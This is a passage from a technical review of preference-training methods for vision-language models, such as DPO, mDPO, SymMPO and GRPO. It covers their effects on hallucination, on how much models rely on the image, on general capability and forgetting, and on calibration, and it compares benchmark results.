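Bunny's coverage fell by 8.2 points, so some of its improvement may come from saying less. LLaVA's hallucination rate fell by 10.2 points while its coverage stayed slightly above the original model's, so saying less can't explain its improvement.

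Both terms contributed to Bunny's MMHal-Bench score, which fell from 2.96 to 2.36 without the image term and to 2.50 without the anchor. The choice of damaged image also mattered. When Wang and colleagues replaced the cropped image with an unrelated photograph, the share of Object HalBench descriptions that mentioned an object not in the image rose from 27.0% to 40.7%. They suggest that an unrelated photograph is too easy to recognise as wrong.

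About half of mDPO's gain over DPO on MMHal-Bench came from the 12 questions that assume something false about the picture, where the average score rose from 1.50 to 4.17. On the 12 questions about attributes, the original Bunny model scored 3.92, DPO 3.25 and mDPO 3.08. Bunny apparently became better at detecting questions that didn't fit the picture, but no better at describing objects' attributes.

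### SymMPO and the term that does not cancel

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, object that mDPO's image term doesn't follow from the mathematics of DPO. In DPO, the sum Z over all possible answers cancels because both answers belong to the same image. When the images differ, the correct margin has an extra term,

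β log( Z(m) / Z(m′) )

which mDPO leaves out. If Z were ten times larger for one image than for the other, the omission would shift the margin by 0.23 with β at 0.1, and the shift would vary from pair to pair. A loss can still work well without a derivation, so the importance of this objection is an empirical question.

Their method, SymMPO, finds a similar photograph m′ for each image m and obtains a preferred answer for each, y and y′. Each answer then serves as the rejected answer for the other image. With r as DPO's implicit reward, the loss is

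L_pair = −log σ( r(m, y) − r(m, y′) ) − log σ( r(m′, y′) − r(m′, y) )

Each comparison uses a single image, so Z cancels. The model also cannot reduce the loss by learning from wording alone. If a preference based only on wording favours y by Δ, the two margins are Δ and −Δ, and the loss becomes −log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ). Its lowest value is 1.386, at Δ = 0, where training starts, so only a preference that changes with the image can reduce the loss.

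The full method keeps the ordinary DPO loss and the anchor, and adds a small penalty for unequal margins. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with all three methods on the same 21,400 image-prompt pairs.

| Training | Object HalBench descriptions with an absent object | MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination | AMBER yes/no accuracy | HallusionBench question-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
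| None | 56.5% | 56.2% | 71.8% | 4.0% |
| DPO | 12.9% | 49.0% | 71.3% | 7.3% |
| mDPO | 19.9% | 50.0% | 80.6% | 6.8% |
| SymMPO | 19.5% | 42.7% | 82.6% | 7.3% |

The last column is the most direct test of whether the model uses the image. In HallusionBench, the model answers the same question about different versions of a picture, and the question-level score counts the question as right only if the model answers correctly for every version. Neither image-contrast method beat ordinary DPO on this measure. Both did much better on AMBER's yes/no questions. DPO had raised the F1 score there from 74.5 to 82.6 without raising accuracy, which could result from a stronger tendency to answer "no".

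Ordinary DPO did best on Object HalBench, including with the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA. Liu and colleagues suggest that their training data, built from machine-written captions, were unreliable about fine details, but this doesn't explain why DPO did best, because all three methods used those data. Without coverage figures, we can't tell whether the DPO model simply named fewer objects.

Removing SymMPO's symmetric loss, which is designed to make the model use the image, raised the share of MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination from 42.7% to 50.0%, or seven more of the 96 answers. Removing the anchor, which resembles supervised fine-tuning, raised the share from 42.7% to 59.4%, or 16 more answers. The anchor therefore mattered more than the symmetric loss on this test.

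### Edited images

A photograph of a similar scene still differs from the original in many ways, so a model can tell the two apart without checking the detail in question. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) instead used an image editor to change one detail in each image, creating 19,453 pairs. An edit of this kind might turn a white cup blue and leave the rest of the kitchen unchanged. On a scale where identical images score 100, the edited images averaged 94.7 for similarity to the originals, compared with 72.9 for images generated from captions.

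In-context visual contrastive optimisation puts both images in one prompt, with an instruction specifying which one to answer about. The two answers share the same input, so the normalising term Z cancels. A second part of the loss trains the model on one image at a time, which is how it will be used.

Deng and colleagues also tried to measure the harm from the missing Z term. Training that compared one answer across two images gave a lower average benchmark score than training that compared two answers for one image. The gap was 1.97 points when the second image was generated and 0.56 points when it was edited. The smaller gap with edited images fits the theory, since nearly identical images should have similar values of Z. However, the two training losses also differ in what they compare, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of Z.

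The next table shows averages over five benchmarks for LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B, a 2024 model, trained on the edited images.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 59.14 |
| DPO | 60.40 |
| mDPO | 62.02 |
| SymMPO, without its ordinary DPO term | 62.11 |
| In-context method | 63.35 |
| In-context method without the anchor | 61.15 |

Removing the anchor lowered the score by 2.20 points, while removing any other part lowered it by at most 0.66. Without the anchor, the method beat ordinary DPO by only 0.75 points. The ablation doesn't include a run of ordinary DPO with an anchor, which would show how much the image contrast adds.

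What the model learned also depended on which details the editor had changed. Accuracy rose from 89.0% to 92.7% on AMBER's existence questions but fell from 74.5% to 70.5% on its relation questions. Only 828 of the edits, about 4%, changed a relation.

### Contrasts from the model's own answers

In P²-DPO (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model writes both answers in each preference pair. It writes the preferred answer from the photograph and a close-up of the region its attention focuses on, and the rejected answer from the photograph with that region partly erased. A second set of pairs contrasts answers to clean and noisy images. An extra calibration loss rewards the model when the preferred answer is more likely given the close-up than given the partly erased image.

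In the ablation with LLaVA-1.5-7B, 29.3% of AMBER descriptions contained a false object after training with the full method. The rate was 33.1% without the calibration loss, 33.6% without the noise pairs and 34.7% without the close-up pairs. All three parts seem to help, but Zhang and colleagues report a rate of 26.7% for the full method in their main results, and the gap between their two figures is about two thirds as large as the effect of the calibration loss.

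On questions about text in photographs, the original model's average attention to the area containing the answer was 14.7 times its attention elsewhere. The ratio rose to 15.6 with ordinary DPO on human-corrected answers and to 18.7 with P²-DPO. Attention alone is weak evidence that the model uses the image, because P²-DPO starts from the observation that a model can attend to the right place and still answer wrongly.

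Performance on noisy images is a better test because it measures the model's answers. With moderate noise, the P²-DPO model scored more than four F1 points higher on POPE than the original model. But the P²-DPO model had been trained on noisy images, so the result may show only that it learned to handle noise.

### The image-swap test

Lee tested directly whether training had given models a preference for real objects that depends on the image. The test uses captions that the original LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote for 500 COCO photographs, with 3,177 mentions of real objects and 534 of invented ones. The captions stay fixed, and each trained model only assigns probabilities to the words. For each object word, Lee calculated

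d = log p_trained(word) − log p_original(word)

and subtracted the average d for invented objects from the average for real ones. A positive result means that training favoured the real objects. Lee then repeated the calculation with a photograph from another caption in place of the true one. If the preference comes from checking the image, it should shrink when the image is wrong.

| Model | Preference for real objects, true image | Preference for real objects, wrong image | Difference |
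|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 4.21 | 0.85 | 3.36 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| CSR | 0.32 | 0.51 | −0.20 |
| HA-DPO | 0.08 | 0.15 | −0.06 |

These are natural logarithms, so CHAIR-DPO's 0.52 means training favoured real objects over invented ones by a factor of 1.7. The factor was the same with the wrong photograph, so the preference must come from the caption's text. Only RLAIF-V learned a large preference that depended on the image. It also kept the largest advantage at equal coverage.

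RLAIF-V's preference comes from suppressing invented objects more than real ones. With the true image, training cut the probability of real objects to about a fifteenth on average and that of invented objects to about a thousandth. Some of this probably reflects a change in style, since the original model wrote the captions and RLAIF-V would have worded them differently. But a general change in style would also appear with the wrong image, so it is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

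The test doesn't show why RLAIF-V stands out. CHAIR-DPO and CSR also trained on the model's own answers, so that can't be the whole reason. RLAIF-V's judge checked every claim and its pairs were balanced for length, which may have left fewer clues in the wording.

RLAIF-V's advantage did not carry over to yes/no questions. Its accuracy on the three POPE sets was 3.4 to 5.6 points below the original model's. Lee added a constant to the original model's preference for "yes" over "no", so that it said "yes" as often as each trained model. The adjusted model's accuracy was within 0.8 points of each of the four trained models', and it gave the same answer as each of them on at least 94% of questions. A constant contains no information about the image, so training had mainly changed how readily the models said "yes" on POPE.

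### Whether supervised fine-tuning has the same fault

Supervised fine-tuning can also teach a model to rely on the question instead of the picture, as happened when Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on correct images.

After the model has learned the style, the supervised loss still trains it to use the image, but DPO can provide little training signal for this. Suppose a demonstration contains "four mugs" and the text alone makes "four" and "five" equally likely. The word "four" adds 0.69 to the supervised loss until the model uses the image to count, however well it has learned the rest of the answer. In DPO, if the wording already gives the preferred answer a margin of 4 over the rejected one, the pair's weight in training has fallen from 0.5 to 0.02, which leaves little signal for learning to count.

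This suggests that supervised fine-tuning is less prone to the problem when the demonstrations contain details that the model can see in the image but can't infer from the text. The argument is only theoretical. Neither Wang and colleagues nor the later image-contrast studies trained a supervised model on the same preferred answers with and without the images, so they provide no matched comparison.

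### What would show better grounding

A matched test would apply supervised fine-tuning and DPO, each once with the images and once without, using the same preferred answers in all four runs. Any improvement without images would come from wording. The further improvement with images would show how much each method learns from them.

The evaluation should use pairs of photographs that differ in one edited detail. For questions, the model should get credit only if it answers correctly for both versions, since a model that ignores the image gives the same answer twice. Some edits should change counts and positions, and some should be of kinds not found in the training data.

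For captions, researchers could count how often the model mentions a cup when it is in the photograph and after the editor has removed it. Suppose the original model mentions it in 80% of the unedited photographs and 30% of the edited ones. If training changes these rates to 60% and 10%, the model mentions cups less often, but the gap is still 50 points. If training changes them to 80% and 10%, the gap grows to 70 points, so the model distinguishes the two kinds of photograph better. Real results would often fall between these cases, so the comparison should also include the original model adjusted to mention cups equally often overall, much as Lee adjusted it on POPE.

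## What preference training costs in general capability

Training a model to hallucinate less can change how well it reads charts, solves problems or answers multiple-choice questions. Researchers call a loss of such general ability the alignment tax and check for it by running general benchmarks before and after training.

Part of the loss in general capability comes from drift away from the reference model. A model's skills share parameters, so training updates that make its captions more cautious also change its answers to questions outside the training data. The KL penalty in RLHF limits drift only on the training prompts. DPO has no separate penalty, and its β limits drift only through the training pairs.

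DPO can also overfit to easy pairs, because with a small β it keeps training on pairs the model already ranks correctly. The model learns little about images from these extra steps and moves further from its starting point. Models also drift without such overfitting, including during supervised fine-tuning.

### LLaVA-RLHF at two sizes

Sun and colleagues tested LLaVA-RLHF on MMBench, a set of 2,974 multiple-choice questions covering 20 abilities. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 52.1% after supervised fine-tuning and 51.4% after RLHF. The 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 57.5% to 60.1%. They took this as a sign that RLHF would not harm the general abilities of larger models.

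Two models can't establish such a trend, especially when they differ in more than size. The larger one took images at a higher resolution, and the reward model used for both was bigger than the smaller model but the same size as the larger one. The smaller model's drop in score amounts to about 21 questions if the score covers the whole benchmark.

The choice of reward also affected scores about as much as size supposedly did. With plain RLHF, the smaller model scored 50.8% with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and 48.9% with the larger reward model. The version with factual captions and fixed rules scored 51.4%. Its training also rewarded correct multiple-choice answers, which may have protected its MMBench score.

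Supervised fine-tuning had a much larger effect than any of these changes. Adding human-labelled questions and captions to the LLaVA data raised the smaller model's score from 38.7% to 52.1%. The multiple-choice questions alone raised it by 9.8 points, so some of the gain probably came from practice with that format.

### Easy pairs and DA-DPO

Qiu and colleagues found a clearer loss of general capability with DPO, which they attribute to overfitting on easy pairs. The gap in implicit reward between easy and hard pairs appeared under three ways of estimating difficulty and varied little across three random seeds. But a model that is learning well should also separate the responses in easy pairs more widely, so the gap alone doesn't show overfitting or link overfitting to the lost capability.

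Their method, DA-DPO, estimates each pair's difficulty with two existing models. CLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image, gives one gap between the preferred and rejected answers. LLaVA-1.5-7B gives another, the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. The method converts both gaps to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them, giving more weight to the model that ranks more of the training pairs correctly. Adding 1 gives a factor b between 1 for the hardest pairs and 2 for the easiest, and the loss becomes

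L = −log σ( b · margin )

where the margin is the usual DPO margin. The strength of each training step is proportional to b · σ(−b · margin). When the margin is zero, this equals 0.5 for the hardest pair and 1 for the easiest, so easy pairs at first get a stronger push. The two are equal at a margin of 0.88. At a margin of 2, the hardest pair still gets 0.12 and the easiest only 0.04. DA-DPO therefore learns easy pairs quickly and then largely leaves them alone.

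The table compares ordinary DPO with DA-DPO on 180,000 preference pairs. SEED-Bench, like GQA, tests general question answering about images. LLaVA-OneVision is a 2024 model.

| Model and training | AMBER descriptions with a false object | AMBER coverage | GQA | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, none | 36.4% | 51.0% | 62.0% | 66.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 35.7% | 58.4% | 45.3% | 57.8% |
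| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DA-DPO | 28.0% | 57.4% | 59.8% | 64.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, none | 33.9% | 52.4% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, DPO | 45.7% | 61.9% | 60.9% | 53.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, DA-DPO | 32.2% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 61.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, none | 70.4% | 74.8% | 59.6% | 75.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, DPO | 59.0% | 66.5% | 55.0% | 73.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, DA-DPO | 51.8% | 64.1% | 59.2% | 75.6% |

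DPO lowered both general scores for every model. DA-DPO recovered much of the loss but never reached the original scores. Models trained with DA-DPO also hallucinated less than those trained with DPO, but LLaVA-OneVision's coverage fell 10.7 points from its original level, so part of its gain may come from saying less. The DPO scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B come from a model that the creators of the preference data released, so differences in set-up may explain some of its large loss.

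DPO lowered the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA's SEED-Bench score by 14 points and the smaller model's by 8.3, but on GQA the smaller model lost far more. These results don't support the idea that larger models avoid losing general capability. Some of the GQA loss may come from a change in answer style. If the scoring requires a short exact answer, a model that has learned to reply in full sentences can lose points even when its answer is right.

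Easy pairs can't be the whole explanation for the damage, because removing them raised one benchmark score and lowered another. When Qiu and colleagues removed the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of pairs, the 7-billion-parameter model's GQA score rose from 45.3% to between 53.3% and 56.3%, but its SEED-Bench score fell from 57.7% to between 50.3% and 52.2%. They suggest that filtering also discards useful variety.

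The choice and amount of data probably matter too. In smaller runs with about 10,000 pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 59.8% on GQA and 63.5% on SEED-Bench after ordinary DPO on AI-rated answers, and 60.7% and 64.5% after ordinary DPO on the human comparisons from LLaVA-RLHF. These smaller losses are consistent with drift that grows as training continues, though the runs also used different kinds of pairs.

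### Better captions, worse yes/no answers

Scores can fall even on tests of hallucination. Long and colleagues also tested their trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on yes/no questions from AMBER and another set called PhD. The table shows these results beside the AMBER caption scores.

| Training | AMBER caption score | AMBER yes/no accuracy | PhD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 83.9 | 66.6 |
| DPO | 77.7 | 71.8 | 61.0 |
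| mDPO | 76.3 | 82.9 | 70.3 |
| SymMPO | 75.5 | 85.4 | 68.0 |
| OPA-DPO | 67.8 | 85.4 | 67.3 |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 83.8 | 66.6 |
| SCAPO, describing the image first | 82.8 | 87.4 | 72.6 |

Ordinary DPO improved the caption score by 1.2 points but cut yes/no accuracy by 12.1, a loss that testing only captions would have missed. Lee found that preference training mainly changed how readily LLaVA models answered "yes" on POPE. A similar shift could have lowered accuracy here, and accuracy alone can't distinguish it from a loss of visual ability.

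On PhD, DPO made the model easier to mislead with text but better at handling images that contradict common sense. Its score on questions with misleading text fell from 68.2 to 52.9 when the text was merely suggestive and from 62.1 to 52.4 when it was false. Its score on those images rose from 59.5 to 67.9.

Preference training does not always cause this loss. mDPO, SymMPO and OPA-DPO all kept yes/no accuracy within a point of the original or raised it. All three include an anchor, which may have helped, but they also contrast answers across different images. GRPO left yes/no accuracy almost unchanged even though it made captions much less complete.

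SCAPO has the highest accuracy in the table, at 87.4%, but the SCAPO model wrote a description of the image before answering, then used both the image and the description. When the untrained model did the same, its accuracy rose from 83.9% to 86.9%. Writing a description therefore accounts for 3.0 points of SCAPO's 3.5-point gain over the untrained model's direct answers. The remaining half-point may come from SCAPO's better descriptions, but there is no score for SCAPO without a description, so its effect on direct answers is unknown.

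SCAPO caused almost no loss on general benchmarks. MMBench fell from 84.8% to 84.4% under the stricter of two scoring rules, MMMU stayed at 53.8%, and five other measures rose slightly. Long and colleagues kept the image encoder frozen and trained for only 312 steps, which probably limited how much the model changed. They ran these tests only on SCAPO, so the results don't show whether DPO would have reduced the same model's general capability.

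### Medical images

Any further training can look useful when it is compared only with the original model. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares nine existing preference methods with supervised fine-tuning on a shared set of 10,000 instructions per model. It uses two medical models of about 7 billion parameters, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision, and averages accuracy over three sets of questions about radiology and pathology images.

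LLaVA-Med scored 38.7% before training, 41.0% after supervised fine-tuning and between 39.0% and 42.0% after training with each of the nine preference methods. HuatuoGPT-Vision scored 49.1% before training, 51.9% after supervised fine-tuning and between 49.6% and 53.2% after preference training. Across the two models, 7 of the 18 preference-trained versions beat supervised fine-tuning, 1 tied with it and 10 did worse. No method was clearly best for both models. Most of the gain from DPO on these questions could therefore have come from extra training of any kind.

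Supervised fine-tuning and one form of preference training both made LLaVA-Med's longer answers less complete. Kim and colleagues had a language model split expert reports on chest X-rays into separate statements and check how many of them the vision-language model's report covered. LLaVA-Med's coverage fell from 15.8% to 11.0% after supervised fine-tuning, and also to 11.0% after DPO with rejected answers that contained errors inserted by GPT-4o. IRPO, which takes both answers in a pair from the model itself, raised coverage to 18.3%. HuatuoGPT-Vision's coverage changed by less than a percentage point under every method, so the pattern may be specific to LLaVA-Med.

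Two experts judged how LLaVA-Med interpreted 40 images in captions and 40 in reports. They counted an error as severe if it could seriously compromise a diagnosis or later reasoning. MMedPO, a preference method designed for medicine, adds noise to the relevant part of the image.

| Training | Captions with severe errors | Captions with minor errors | Reports with severe errors | Reports with minor errors |
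|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 7.5% | 82.5% | 15.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 85.0% | 15.0% | 77.5% | 17.5% |
| DPO with inserted errors | 50.0% | 30.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| MMedPO | 67.5% | 17.5% | 60.0% | 35.0% |

Here DPO produced fewer severe errors than supervised fine-tuning, an advantage that the accuracy scores did not reflect. These errors appeared in 20 of its 40 captions, compared with 34 after supervised fine-tuning, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But minor errors became more common, and only 20% of its captions had no errors, so the model was still far from safe for medical use.

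The kinds of error also changed. DPO reduced the number of captions that mistook one type of image for another, such as a pathology slide for a clinical photograph, from 11 to 5, but the number that named the wrong body part rose from 6 to 11. Both DPO and supervised fine-tuning made LLaVA-Med's reports less specific about location. Statements that were too vague, such as "right lung" where the expert wrote "right lower lobe", rose from 9 to 22 with DPO and to 24 with supervised fine-tuning.

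Kim and colleagues then built 10,000 new preference pairs around these errors. They used GPT-4o to change one detail in a good answer, such as "right" to "left", and searched for a similar image that differed in the same respect. LLaVA-Med scored 45.5% when trained on contrasting answers, 45.6% on contrasting images and 45.4% on both. All three scores are at least 3.4 points above the best existing method and 4.4 above supervised fine-tuning. On questions about the type of image, accuracy reached about 69%, compared with 56.2% after supervised fine-tuning.

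This gain may not have come from the contrasts. The new set contained only examples that mentioned the relevant details, while the supervised model had learned from a general sample. Three different contrasts also gave nearly the same score, which would fit with much of the gain coming from the choice of examples. Supervised fine-tuning on the new preferred answers would test this. The experiment covered only question answering with LLaVA-Med, so it doesn't show whether the reports improved.

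### Forgetting after supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning can reduce general capability more than DPO did in any of the experiments above. The evidence comes mostly from teaching models new tasks rather than from reducing hallucination, and it compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on questions that have checkable answers. It therefore has little direct bearing on DPO.

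In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven sets of image questions, one after another. By the end, accuracy on the seven sets had fallen from its peak by an average of 10.4 points with supervised fine-tuning and 2.3 points with GRPO. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, dropped from 95.2% to 76.1% with supervised fine-tuning and from 95.6% to 93.0% with GRPO.

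Training also affected abilities it had not targeted. When the model reasoned before answering, supervised fine-tuning lowered MMMU from 52.1% to 40.1%, MMLU-Pro, a text-only exam, from 47.5% to 30.6%, and POPE from 86.6% to 81.4%. GRPO raised the three original scores to 54.2%, 48.3% and 88.5%. A supervised model trained on all seven sets at once still scored only 33.2% on MMLU-Pro, so learning the tasks in sequence was not the main cause of that loss.

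The comparison favours GRPO in some ways. Its learning rate was a tenth of the rate for supervised fine-tuning, and smaller steps can mean less drift. GRPO also trained the model to write out its reasoning, and when the models answered directly instead, supervised fine-tuning lowered POPE by only 0.7 points. The GRPO-trained model learned less of some new material. On PathVQA, a pathology test, it scored 41.3%, compared with 62.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 21.8% for the original model.

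Lai and colleagues think GRPO is stable because it doesn't update the model on questions where every sampled answer gets the same reward. Supervised fine-tuning still pushes the model towards the reference answer on such questions. Removing the KL penalty barely changed accuracy on the seven sets, but training became unstable and needed restarts. It also lowered the score with reasoning on POPE, a hallucination benchmark, from 88.5% to 74.2%.

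### The source of the answers

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, tested whether the algorithm or the training answers cause forgetting. They taught Qwen2.5-VL-7B to put nine shuffled tiles of a photograph back in order, a task on which it had scored zero. They trained three supervised models with the same batch size and learning rate but different sets of answers. The first set contained only the tile order, the second added reasoning by GPT-4o, and the third contained correct answers with reasoning by a GRPO-trained version of the model. RefCOCO tests whether a model can locate an object from a description.

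| Training | Puzzles solved | RefCOCO | POPE | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90.0 | 86.2 | 51.3 |
| Supervised, tile order only | 80% | 32.9 | 16.3 | 22.4 |
| Supervised, GPT-4o's reasoning | 78% | 52.5 | 74.1 | 46.1 |
| Supervised, GRPO model's reasoning | 81% | 81.4 | 83.1 | 48.8 |
| GRPO | 75% | 89.4 | 86.0 | 50.0 |

Much of the collapse in the second row probably comes from a change in answer format. After learning to answer with lists of digits, the model often gave such lists when asked to locate an object. It scored zero on MMStar, a multiple-choice test where guessing would do better. The model may still have the underlying knowledge, but a user would find it useless for those tasks.

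The two sets with reasoning provide a better comparison, and there the source of the answers made a large difference. The original model found GPT-4o's reasoning much less likely than that of its GRPO-trained version. Zhang and colleagues explain why this matters with an approximation for one small training step. If u is a training answer, v is an answer that reflects an old skill and η is the learning rate, then

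change in log p(v) ≈ η · ∇log p(u) · ∇log p(v)

Swapping u and v gives the same result. So if learning the old skills made u more likely, a step that reinforces u should tend to support the old skills too. The approximation holds for single steps, so it plausibly explains the pattern but does not prove it for a whole training run.

They conclude that the training answers matter more than the algorithm. That fits the differences between the supervised models, but GRPO still kept 8 more points on RefCOCO than the best supervised model. Its lower learning rate may explain some of that gap. The result favours reducing hallucination with demonstrations close to what the model would write itself, both to improve accuracy and to preserve its other abilities.

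Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily restore abilities lost during earlier supervised fine-tuning. *ViSurf* (2025) reports that scores for reading charts and documents fell after supervised fine-tuning on other tasks, whether or not reinforcement learning followed, but held up under reinforcement learning alone. Comparing a model before and after preference training therefore misses any loss from earlier supervised fine-tuning.

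### Forgetting after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning preserves general capability less well when the training tasks are harder. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that earlier studies used old datasets that the models may already have seen. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B in sequence on five datasets from 2025, covering medical textbooks, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. The average score on 11 other benchmarks fell from 59.5 to 44.9 with supervised fine-tuning and to 53.1 with GRPO.

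GRPO protected grounding better than supervised fine-tuning on some tests but not all. The POPE score fell from 87.2 to 84.6 with supervised fine-tuning and to 83.7 with GRPO. On CountBenchQA, a counting test, the score fell from 82.9 to 66.8 with supervised fine-tuning and to 70.1 with GRPO. These losses occurred even though neither kind of training was meant to change how the model describes images.

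Luo and colleagues trace the problem to the prompts on which GRPO's KL penalty measures drift. The penalty compares the old and new models on questions from the current task, but forgetting depends on how they differ on earlier tasks. If B is the range of possible rewards, T the maximum answer length in tokens and D the average KL divergence per token on an earlier task, they show that

change in average reward on the earlier task ≤ B · √( T · D / 2 )

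For rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 100 tokens, a divergence of 0.0002 limits the loss to 0.1, or 10 percentage points on a right-or-wrong test. At 0.02 the limit is 1, the largest loss possible, so it guarantees nothing. The formula is little use for predicting a loss, but it shows why a small divergence on the training prompts offers no guarantee for other prompts.

Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, found that sampled answers with identical rewards differed widely in how far they departed from the earlier model, and that larger departures went with more forgetting. Standard GRPO treats such answers alike, so the reward can't guide the model towards the changes least likely to cause forgetting.

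One remedy is to mix old data into the new training. On the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Lai and colleagues found that using 25% old data reduced the average loss under supervised fine-tuning from 4.4 to 2.8 points, still more than GRPO's 0.4. Old data are not always available, so Luo and colleagues penalise changes to the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks. With this penalty, Qwen3-VL-4B kept its POPE score at 87.1 and raised its average on the 11 benchmarks to 64.3. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen parameters did little to stop the model forgetting the five training tasks. Even with the targeted penalty, the model lost 19 points on RealWorldQA, which tests spatial understanding in everyday scenes.

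## Whether the model's confidence can still be trusted

Training reduces errors about images but doesn't eliminate them, so it matters whether a model signals which answers to doubt. Suppose someone asks whether a blurred photograph shows a cup. The model may give the word "yes" a probability of 70%, which a developer can read from its output. It may write that it is 90% sure. Or it may reply that the photograph is too blurred to tell. Researchers use the word "calibration" for all three behaviours, but training can change one without changing the others.

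Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. It can be computed from the model's answer probabilities or from the confidence it states. Abstention needs other measures, because a model can fail by answering when the image doesn't show enough to support an answer or by refusing when it does.

### Why preference training sharpens probabilities

Suppose the model can't tell apart a set of photographs in which the cup is red in 60% and brown in 40%. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to give "red" a probability of 60%, which is perfectly calibrated.

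Reinforcement learning has a different optimum. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, "red" averages 0.6 and "brown" averages 0.4, so without a KL penalty the best policy answers "red" every time. With the penalty, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of "red" over "brown" by exp(0.2/β). If β is 0.1, odds of 1.5 to 1 become 11 to 1, and the probability of "red" rises from 60% to 92%, although "red" is still right only 60% of the time.

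DPO can sharpen the probabilities further. If "red" wins 60% of its comparisons with "brown", the DPO loss is lowest when

β log( new odds / old odds ) = log( 0.6 / 0.4 )

With β at 0.1, the odds grow 58-fold and the probability of "red" reaches 99%. Training usually stops well before these optima. Sharper probabilities can also be an improvement if the original model was underconfident.

### Evidence from text models

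The best-known early evidence comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which found that the model's calibration on text questions was worse after RLHF. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites several other studies with similar findings. The training in those studies usually combined supervised fine-tuning with RLHF, so comparing models before and after it can't show which stage worsened calibration.

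In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared the methods by training Qwen3-4B, a small text model, in three ways on the same data from seven benchmarks. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one; 50% is no better than guessing.

| Further training | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Right answer ranked above wrong |
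|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 16.3 | 80.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 3.4 | 87.9% |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 13.5 | 80.9% |
| DPO | 81.3% | 11.7 | 78.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly reduced calibration error the most, but GRPO and DPO also reduced it, which Xie and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy. Qwen3-4B had already gone through GRPO before the experiment, so the result shows that supervised fine-tuning can repair calibration but is weaker evidence on whether preference training damages it. The training data also included questions about whether a given answer was correct, so the supervised model had direct practice at judging its own answers.

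Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up information whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions it looked up from 25% to 31% with the original model, but from 1.6% to 83.5% with the supervised one. The threshold had little effect with the original model because that model's confidence was nearly always close to 0% or 100%.

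*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports a similar contrast. GRPO produced models about 3% more accurate than those from supervised fine-tuning but left them extremely overconfident, while supervised fine-tuning cut the calibration error to about 7 points on one dataset and 4 on another. However, only the GRPO models wrote out their reasoning before deciding.

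*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning alone can distort a vision-language model's answer probabilities. When InternVL3-9B reasoned before answering questions from MathVista, a set of mathematical problems with images, its calibration error rose from 4.7 to 20.0 points. This is probably because the model has already reached an answer in its reasoning, so it gives that answer a high probability even when the reasoning is wrong. In all 16 comparisons, agreement between several sampled answers was a better guide to correctness with reasoning than without it. Someone using a reasoning model may therefore get a better idea of whether an answer is right by asking the same question several times than by reading the model's probabilities.

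Developers can also try to correct overconfidence after training. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw token scores by a constant, which spreads the probabilities more evenly. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that, for a DPO-trained version of the text model Mistral-7B, this only partly removed the overconfidence on unfamiliar kinds of data.

### A changed threshold for "yes"

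The clearest evidence from preference-trained vision-language models comes from the yes/no questions in POPE, on which RLAIF-V scored below the original LLaVA-1.5-7B. Lee reproduced RLAIF-V's accuracy by adding a constant to the original model's log( p(yes) / p(no) ) so that it answered "yes" as often as RLAIF-V did. Lee chose the constant on half the images and compared the two models on the other half.

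| POPE set | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, RLAIF-V | "Yes" answers, original | "Yes" answers, RLAIF-V | RLAIF-V's accuracy minus the shifted original's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random objects | 88.4% | 82.8% | 40.6% | 33.5% | −0.12 points |
| Common objects | 87.2% | 82.3% | 41.8% | 34.0% | −0.20 points |
| Objects that often appear together | 85.1% | 81.7% | 43.9% | 34.6% | −0.17 points |

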